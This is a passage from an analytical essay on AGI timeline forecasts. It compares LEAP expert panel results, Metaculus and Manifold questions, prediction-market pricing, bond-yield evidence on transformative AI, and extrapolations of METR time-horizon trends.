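These conversions are approximate because they multiply group medians, and the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 50%, and their respective conditional probabilities for 2050 are 90%, 50% and 20%. Their overall probabilities for 2050 are then 85.5%, 40% and 10%, and the median of 40% matches the product of the group medians. If the same numbers were paired differently, 95% with 20%, 80% with 90%, and 50% with 50%, the overall probabilities would be 19%, 72% and 25%. The median would then be 25%, although the product of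 the group medians would still be 40%.

People who think AGI is likely this century probably also tend to expect it sooner, as in the first pairing, so 40% is a reasonable estimate for the median expert. A more exact figure would require multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

### When the panel is its own judge

A question about AGI needs a judge, because companies and critics may still disagree about whether a system qualifies long after its release. The 2022 tournament relied on Bostrom to decide. LEAP relies on a majority of its own panelists, so the outcome depends less on one person's judgement and the institute has a result to score forecasts against. But respondents must also predict their colleagues' opinions. Someone who is 90% sure of AGI this century, but sees a one-in-nine chance that the panel would refuse to recognise it, should answer 80%. LEAP is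 also due to end in 2028, so the panel's vote is hypothetical for most of the period in question.

The rule also makes the forecast dates later. A qualifying system does not count as AGI for LEAP while a company keeps it for its own research, and the panel may take a while to agree that it qualifies after a commercial launch. LEAP's dates are therefore probably too late for someone worried about what happens inside the laboratories, even if its members are right about the technology.

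Using the panel as judge caused more problems in a question from LEAP's first wave. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. On average, experts expected 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress.

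The institute first reported that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of rapid progress. In November 2025, commenters on *Introducing LEAP* objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. They compared this to an election forecast, where a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have much more than a 55% chance of winning.

The probability a panelist gives to rapid progress can differ considerably from the share of the panel they expect to choose it. Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 12% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 15%, or about 23%. Another panelist gives rapid progress a 30% chance but thinks the panel will be reluctant to admit it, with 60% choosing it if it happens and 7% if it doesn't. That also comes to about 23%, so the published average is compatible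 with either belief.

The institute accepted the point and corrected both the announcement and its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), to say that 23% is the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose rapid progress. The correction could not remove errors in the answers themselves. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread the question and given his own probability, and others may have done the same without noticing. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this problem because panelists give the probability that a majority will agree.

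Critics also complained that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it writes literature reviews at the level of a capable doctoral student. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people. Respondents who expected AI to stall in 2025 had no slower scenario to choose. Calling so much progress "slow" might have led respondents to treat faster progress as normal.

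A member of the research team replied that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. This answers the criticism that sceptics had no option to choose. But it also means the 28% includes both people who expect a standstill and people who expect substantial progress, so it is a poor measure of how many experts doubt that AI will keep improving. The software part of the scenario also looks less ambitious now that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model has completed three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability.

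Another argument about reporting followed in February 2026, over the institute's summary of the fifth wave. The summary called superforecasters the most bullish group on automated forecasting, with a median prediction that AI would beat their benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report "tells a very different story". Good Judgment has a reputation to defend as the organisation most closely associated with superforecasters, but its complaint is another reason to check LEAP's headline figures against the questions behind them.

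### Forecasts since the summer of 2026

LEAP's later published results are more about risks than timelines. In its ninth wave, cited in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts gave a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict an AI release by 2030. LEAP's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system, so such a restriction could delay that milestone without slowing research.

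The AGI dates of spring 2026 therefore remain LEAP's most recent, and they predate news that changed other forecasters' minds. Lifland and colleagues report that in November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They based their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on that estimate. Different definitions explain part of the gap between their forecast and LEAP's, but anyone who expects such a system in 2027, and rapid progress after it, would find a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 far too low. LEAP's members may have changed their forecasts since the spring, though in the nine months before it, 74% of those who answered the impact question twice changed their answer by no more than one level.

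Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop. "Might" could mean a small or a large probability, so the report can't be compared directly with LEAP's percentages.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He thinks many forecasters are reacting to evidence they should have taken into account months earlier. If so, part of the sudden shift is a correction of outdated forecasts, and it would be a mistake to expect the dates to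 keep moving that fast.

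## Prediction markets, forecasting platforms and financial markets

LEAP last published AGI dates in the spring of 2026, whereas forecasting websites and exchanges let people revise their estimates at any time. On an exchange, people can also make money by trading against a price they think is wrong. But few people bet on AGI, and some of the best-known contracts are about a different event. Investors trade enormous sums in bonds, but AI is only one of many things that affect bond prices.

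### Pooled forecasts, play money and real money

Nobody trades on Metaculus, so it is not strictly a prediction market, although people often use that term for any website that shows a percentage. Each forecaster enters a probability, or a curve over possible dates, and the site combines the entries, giving recent ones more weight. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the result as a "wisdom of crowds" aggregate. Forecasters earn points for accuracy, but they may wait decades for any points on a question about AGI, and many who answered it years ago may never have updated their forecasts.

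Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana. A "yes" share pays one mana if the event happens, so a price of 0.30 appears as a 30% chance. Software raises the price each time someone buys a "yes" share. Anyone can create a question, and its creator usually judges the outcome.

Traders bet real money on Kalshi and Polymarket. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. Traders post the prices at which they will buy or sell, and a trade occurs when two offers match.

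### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus has a weaker and a stronger question about when AGI will arrive, and a separate one about how soon superintelligence would follow. A user called Anthony (2020) opened the weaker question in January 2020. It asks for a single system that can do four things:

- pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation;
- score 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to;
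- match the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

The stronger question is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). It requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio and has judges who are trying to expose the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, average 90% on a broad exam of academic knowledge with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt.

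| Date of reading | Median, weaker question | Median, stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | about 2070 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | between June and October 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| April 2026 | | August 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |

The latest archived reading for the stronger question is the Longterm Wiki's copy, from April 2026 or a little earlier. For the weaker question, it is a June 2026 listing by Metaculus. No reading from October to December 2026 is available, so the table misses the period when several other forecasters moved their forecasts to much earlier dates.

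Sarma and colleagues say Metaculus's AGI estimates fell from 50 years away to five. That fits the February 2025 median of April 2030 on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Within eight months, the median date had moved back by more than three years, and by April 2026 it had moved only about a year earlier again.

The median forecast for Metaculus' weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, was two years away in December 2024 and still two years away eighteen months later. The question's criteria probably explain why the date kept moving back, though forecasters could also reasonably hold this view if they thought the yearly chance was constant. Forecasters may be predicting when somebody will bother to run the required tests. Current models can do much harder mathematics than the SAT requires, but a company that trains its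 models on a large part of the internet can hardly show that they saw fewer than ten SAT exams, as the question requires. The contest that defined the question's Turing test no longer takes place.

The model car creates a similar problem for the stronger question, because someone who expects superintelligence in 2029 could still answer 2033 if they think a capable robot will take that long. In other ways the test may be too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% in April 2026, which means traders expected the market's creator not to regard the qualifying system as AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the percentage means little, but the doubt is reasonable because a system could pass two exams and a conversation test and still be unable to run a research project.

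In October 2025, forecasters on the stronger question gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2028, 50% by June 2033 and 75% by June 2045. If the probability rises evenly between the last two dates, it reaches about 57% by the end of 2036. LEAP's answers implied roughly 15% by the same date, but its definition of AGI sets a much higher standard for professional work, which probably explains much of the gap.

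### AGI years and AGI announcements

Manifold's best-known AGI market is a series by the user RemNi, with one question for each coming year. The series defines AGI as a system that could in theory perform any intellectual task a human can, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience. This definition doesn't require a robot, so it is closer to what most people mean by AGI, but somebody has to judge whether a system qualifies. In early 2025 traders gave a 14% chance of AGI before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029.

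A newer estimate comes from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the criteria of Metaculus's stronger question. In April 2026 the market had 23 traders and an expected year of 2036, about four years later than the Metaculus median. The two groups may not have disagreed, because Manifold's figure is an average, and a small chance of a very late arrival raises an average more than a median. For example, if AGI were equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2048, the median would be 2032 and the average would be 2036.

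The real-money contracts that attracted attention in early 2025 were on whether OpenAI would announce AGI that year. Polymarket's price was 27% and Kalshi's was 24%, both well above the 14% that Manifold's traders gave to AGI itself. The markets had different traders, but a higher price for an announcement makes sense because a company can announce AGI for publicity without having built it. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the term, because Microsoft reportedly stood to lose access to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. OpenAI made no such announcement in 2025.

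The newest real-money prices available for these contracts are nearly two years old, so they don't show what traders think now. Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* covers the same kind of question for four companies. In March 2026, it put the chance of announcing AGI before 2027 at 12% for OpenAI, 11% each for Anthropic and xAI, and 10% for Google DeepMind. Each company's own definition of AGI applies, and only an official statement counts. These prices are poor evidence about AGI, and even weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a company could make an exaggerated claim that resolves the question as "yes", or build AGI without announcing it and leave the answer at "no".

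### Why a price can differ from a probability

Even a well-worded contract may trade at a price some way from the true probability. Suppose that AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and that a trader could earn 5% a year elsewhere. That is a realistic alternative: the two-year US Treasury yield was 4.86% in EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), published in early December. If the contract pays out in four years, the trader should value it at

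$0.30 / 1.05⁴ ≈ $0.25

Someone who buys "yes" at 25 cents must think the chance of AGI is above 25% to earn interest on the money tied up. Adding that interest to the price doesn't give the market's overall estimate, because the buyer of "no" has money tied up too. To earn 5% a year for four years, the buyer of "yes" at 25 cents needs at least a 30% chance of winning (0.25 × 1.05⁴ ≈ 0.30), and the buyer of "no" at 75 cents needs at least a 91% chance (0.75 × 1.05⁴ ≈ 0.91). A trade at these prices therefore requires one person who puts the chance of AGI at 30% or more and another who puts it at 9% or less. People whose estimates lie in between do better to stay out, so the price doesn't reflect their opinions.

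For unlikely events, the same effect can make the price too high. If AGI has a 2% chance of arriving by some date and "yes" costs 5 cents, a trader can buy "no" for 95 cents and expect to get back 98. Over four years, that is a return of 0.8% a year. Few traders will correct the price when government bonds pay several times as much.

Some exchanges, including Kalshi, have reduced this problem by paying interest on open positions. If the exchange pays 4% and the trader could earn 5% elsewhere, a 30% chance is worth about 29 cents instead of 25.

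Paying interest does not solve the problems of thin trading or disputes over the outcome. In a market with ten traders, one enthusiast can move the price a long way, and nobody may care enough to move it back. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* led to a dispute over whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would remain free to use. The creator thought it was still free, then discovered he had been using a paid subscription he had forgotten about, and settled the question as "no". Another trader argued that he should have cancelled the question, because a model that was not free at the start of the year could not "remain" free. Similar disputes could surely arise over whether a machine can do "any intellectual task".

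Another distortion is specific to bets on advanced AI. By the time the winner collects, AI may have made the world so rich that an extra dollar matters less, or nobody may be alive to spend it. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 30% chance and thinks a dollar would be worth half as much to them in a world with AGI as in a world without it. A contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives then has an expected value of 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, while a dollar kept in cash is worth 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 1 = 0.85 on average. Ignoring interest, the trader should pay at most 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18 cents, for the contract.

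The bias can go the other way. A trader who also believes the chance is 30%, but expects that AGI would take their job, may value a dollar twice as highly in that world, and by the same method should pay up to 46 cents.

### The case for watching interest rates

The value people place on a future dollar distorts bets on AGI, but it also determines bond prices. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that if investors expected AI to transform the world, their expectations would show up in real interest rates (rates after inflation). They consider both AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction.

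If people expect superintelligence to bring either rapid economic growth or human extinction, they have less reason to save. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years gains little by going without things today, and someone who expects to be dead gains nothing. As people save less and try to borrow more, interest rates rise. Stock prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth would raise both profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

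The standard formula for this is the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = impatience + curvature × growth

Impatience is how much people prefer consumption now to the same consumption a year later. Curvature is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With a curvature of 1, a 10% rise in consumption makes an extra dollar about 10% less valuable. Chow and colleagues use a curvature of 1 and an impatience of 1% a year. If consumption per person grows by 1% a year, the real interest rate is 1% + 1 × 1% = 2%, close to the rate in rich countries at the time. If consumption grows by 30% a year, the rate is 31%.

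The result doesn't depend much on the exact curvature. Economists' estimates of it run from about 0.5 to 5, and even the lowest gives a rate of 16% when growth is 30%. The risk of extinction works like additional impatience, so a 3% chance of extinction each year adds about three percentage points to the rate.

Real rates were far below such levels in January 2023, when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong. They have evidence that real rates and growth are linked when growth is ordinary. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds have tended to come before faster growth, and forecasts covering 89 countries show real rates rising with expected growth. But expected growth was nowhere near 30% in any of those countries,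 so applying the formula to explosive growth from AI means going far beyond the data.

The figure of 31% also assumes that investors are certain of explosive growth and that it starts at once. A bond's price depends on the average of what its payment would be worth in each possible future. If there is a 20% chance that AI makes the payment worthless to its holder, the price falls by a fifth, and it can't fall further however fast the economy would grow in that case. For a bond that would otherwise yield 2%, the highest possible yield *y* is given by

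1 + *y* = 1.02 / (1 − *p*)^(1/*h*)

where *p* is the chance that AI makes the payment worthless before the bond matures and *h* is the number of years to maturity.

| Chance of a transformation before the bond matures | Largest rise in a 10-year yield | Largest rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 7.3 points | 2.4 points |

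Bond yields can therefore rule out the idea that investors are nearly sure a transformation is imminent. But it is hard to tell from yields whether investors see a 20% chance or none, especially at long maturities, because government deficits and central banks routinely move yields by a percentage point or more.

Halperin himself now draws a similarly modest conclusion. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thinks this is evidence against growth of 10% or 30% arriving soon, but says an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect. If superintelligence existed by 2036 but took years to affect the economy, it would be even harder to detect in today's yields.

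### Why rapid growth might not raise rates

Most objections concern whether growth would make an extra dollar less valuable. Chow and colleagues discuss several. One is that people would still have a strong reason to save if AI invented new goods, such as a treatment that added decades of healthy life, however cheap food and clothes became. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Another objection is that people may care mainly about how they compare with their neighbours, so growth that lifted everyone equally would leave them no less eager for money. In both cases the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

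Some critics doubt that fear of extinction from AI would lead people to borrow more. Someone who fears extinction but isn't certain of it still has to plan to repay their loans if they survive. Few people who worry about AI seem to have borrowed as much as they can to spend now.

Uncertainty about growth lowers real interest rates. With a curvature of 1, Chow and colleagues' formula subtracts half the variance of growth, so a standard deviation of 30 percentage points would lower the real rate by 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. That is small compared with the 29-point increase that explosive growth would bring if it were certain, but it could outweigh the effect of a modest increase in expected growth, particularly if investors feared that AI might also leave them poorer.

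Who gets richer matters more for interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect their share of AI income to depend on how much wealth they own when AI arrives. They compete to accumulate wealth, and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough. According to Blockworks, a second paper by Maresca finds the opposite. Workers who expect to lose their wages, and who can't invest in risky assets such as shares, put more money into safe ones. The safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%.

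That second result is a serious problem for using interest rates to forecast AI. In a country where shareholders get rich and everyone else is afraid, government bond rates could be low even if many people believed AGI was close.

### Bond yields around model releases

One way to find out which effect is stronger is to look at yields when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines yields around releases of major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower inflation expectations can't be the whole explanation.

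Thirty dates is a small sample, and plenty of other news affected bonds in those years. To check whether chance could have produced the pattern, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. For ten-year Treasury bonds, in a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, less than 1% of the random sets were as extreme as the real one. The result remains statistically significant after correcting for the many kinds of bond tested, with a p-value of about 0.04. With a window of 30 days on either side, the corrected p-value is 0.13, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standards. The evidence is fairly convincing for a short-term fall but weaker for a lasting one.

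Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by how the median of Metaculus's stronger AGI question moved over the surrounding weeks. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, when forecasters had come to expect AGI sooner, which is the opposite of what the argument for watching interest rates predicts. Yield changes around the other 13 were smaller and not statistically significant.

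This sorting depends on a question that requires a robot to build a model car, so a release could count as bad news even if it was impressive in every other way. Andrews and Farboodi found signs of this, since even the 13 "bad" releases seem to have been mildly good news on other questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040.

If a simple model of the economy is taken at face value, the average release made investors expect annual consumption growth to be 0.049 percentage points lower, or made them see the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, extinction or unlimited abundance, as about 0.098 points lower. Either would be an odd response to a better AI model, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI's profits may go to wealthy people who save much of what they receive, which increases demand for safe bonds. Or the people who hold those bonds may expect to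 lose out, as in Maresca's second paper. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that falling yields reflect optimism about AI, because growth from AI would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield.

Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developer can run, but rose around the release of open models, which anyone can download. This would fit with investors caring about who captures the gains, but the comparison is between two small groups of dates, and the difference could have other causes.

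These studies are good evidence that investors take AI news seriously enough for it to affect bonds with no direct connection to AI, but they don't show when investors expect AGI. They also weaken Chow and colleagues' 2023 inference that low yields show investors think AGI is far off, because good news about AI could also lower yields.

### Real interest rates in 2026

Real rates rose sharply in 2026, which at first seems to support the original argument. In August, inflation-adjusted borrowing costs in major economies reached their highest level in more than a decade (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). The US 30-year real yield was above 3%, while expected inflation stayed near 2.4%, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026, *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率*). In September, *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) confirmed that most of the increase in ten-year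 yields since February was in real rates. The ten-year real yield then rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% ten days later (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*), and was 2.91% on 2 December.

AI could be raising bond yields in two ways, which have different implications for forecasting. Investors may expect faster growth, which raises interest rates under the Ramsey rule. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank suggested this in August (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Or technology companies may be borrowing so much to build data centres that lenders can demand higher interest. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in the whole of 2025. This borrowing reflects what the companies expect to earn, but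 their lenders need not have any view about AGI.

Analysts at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and thought that inflation and government deficits mattered more, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). A fifth of a one-point rise would be 0.2 points, which corresponds to annual growth 0.2 percentage points higher under the Ramsey rule with a curvature of 1. That is far below explosive growth.

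Other analysts doubt that AI explains even this much. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, studied the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day windows around AI releases, however, it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, depending on which of four estimates is used. News about government budgets accounted for about 20% of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. AI could still have contributed, because the windows exclude what investors learn about it on other days, such as when a company announces a new data centre.

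Treasury yields reacted differently to two bouts of worry about AI in the autumn. On 15 October, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points to 5.10%, although inflation reports that week would normally have pushed it up. Yardeni (2026) calls this episode an AI scare in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*. In early November, AI shares fell sharply on worries about limits on data centres, but long-term yields hardly moved. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) takes this as evidence that investors are worried about government debt instead. A few days of trading can't settle the matter, particularly because the November worries were about regulation, not the technology itself.

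If AI accounts for all of the ten-year real yield above 2%, which is a generous assumption, the formula behind the table turns a yield of 2.91% into about an 8.5% chance that AI makes the bond's payment worthless to its holder by December 2036. The chance would be somewhat higher if the payment kept part of its value, and higher again if frightened savers were holding yields down. It would be lower if deficits explain most of the increase in yields, as Brooks and ING's analysts believe. The estimate is for explosive growth or extinction within ten years, and superintelligence could exist by then without having caused either.

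## Forecasts built from trends and models

Modellers base their forecasts on AI's measured progress rather than on opinions or market prices. They choose something that has grown steadily, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete, decide what level would count as the milestone, and calculate when the trend will reach that level. Many then move the date earlier to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

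The calculation is usually short. If a quantity now stands at *A*, must reach *B* and doubles every *d* months, then

waiting time = *d* × log₂(*B* / *A*)

where the logarithm counts the doublings still to come. Getting *A* wrong by a factor of two shifts the answer by only one doubling, whereas getting *d* wrong by a factor of two doubles or halves the whole wait. *B* causes the most trouble, because nobody has seen the milestone yet.

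In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based *B* on biology. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a network as capable as a human brain, and when somebody could afford it as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. Her lowest "biological anchor" was roughly the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. Her highest was the computation performed by all nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹. She gave transformative AI a 50% chance by about 2050, and in 2022 moved that date to about 2040. Because the anchors were 17 orders of magnitude apart, the date depended heavily on how she weighted them. AI has since become capable enough for forecasters to extrapolate from what it can do instead of from biological anchors.

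### Extrapolating time horizons

The trend that forecasters use most comes from the evaluator METR. Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each AI model six attempts at every task, fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

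The hours in a time horizon describe how hard the work is for people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

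The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

A working month is about 167 hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6 doublings, or about 9 months at the current rate. A working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, which would be September 2028. These dates depend on the shape of the curve as well as its current speed:

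| Horizon to reach | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | First doubling 3.6 months, each later one 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 9 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| 2,000 hours | 22 months | 43 months | 17 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 34 months | 67 months | 23 months |

The last column uses a rule from one of the models behind *AI 2027*. The first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after three years. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the blogger titotal, argues that this formula guarantees a date for unlimited ability almost regardless of today's horizon, and that the historical data give little reason to choose it over other curves.

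Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, replied that an AI able to do anything people can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite horizon by definition. He also argued that moving from one-year tasks to two-year tasks should require fewer new skills than moving from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. Both arguments are reasons to expect some acceleration, but neither supports the specific figure of 10%. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. But growth has since sped up, which is some evidence for Lifland's view.

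Errors in measuring how long humans take to complete the tasks affect the forecasts less than the shape of the curve does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That error, 1.2 doublings, would move any date in the first column by a little over four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. He could not test whether METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could distort the trend.

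Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, he found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the earlier growth looks more impressive than it was. But outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the similar difficulty within it cannot explain why horizons have kept growing quickly since they passed an hour.

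### Why a working year is not AGI

METR gives several reasons why a long horizon on its graph would not mean that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often post the graph to suggest this. METR's human testers know no more about a project than a new hire or freelancer would, so a 2,000-hour horizon would not match a year's work by an experienced employee. The tasks also come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

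Most jobs are also messier than the tests, which have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two exceptions to the trend in the November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check, so the trend might not carry over to this kind of judgement.

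Figures from OpenAI give a rough idea of the gap between tests and real research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That amounts to a 50% horizon of about three hours, a ninth of METR's 27 hours. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ. If that ratio held, real work would lag the tests by a little over three doublings, or less than a year at the current rate. The lag would be much longer if progress is slower on work that is hard to check. OpenAI's estimate of the completion rate doubled in seven months, from 23% in March.

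Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. AGI is a much more demanding milestone than an automated coder.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. In December 2025 its new model gave later dates, mainly because the team had come to expect less of a research speed-up from AI that could not yet do all the coding itself. The team has moved its dates earlier in each update since. These are two of its members' medians for an automated coder:

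| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that by April, new models had kept up the fast trend in time horizons that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder needed, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at his new rate, so his impression of one model accounts for a good part of the change in his forecast date.

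In August the team added two ways of setting the target. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, which the team prefers, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain, defined as uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI had doubled engineers' speed, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

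This method depends much less on whether growth is faster than exponential, which partly answers titotal's criticism. But it needs a reliable figure for today's uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 times in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR trial found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which would put the date between spring 2029 and spring 2030.

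Both sources are weak, because employees may overestimate how much AI helps them and METR (2026) calls its own trial unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so those who did take part were probably the ones AI helped least. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times by May 2026. Lifland and his co-authors were encouraged that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for an automated coder. However, they fed all three targets into the same model of how fast AI progresses, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

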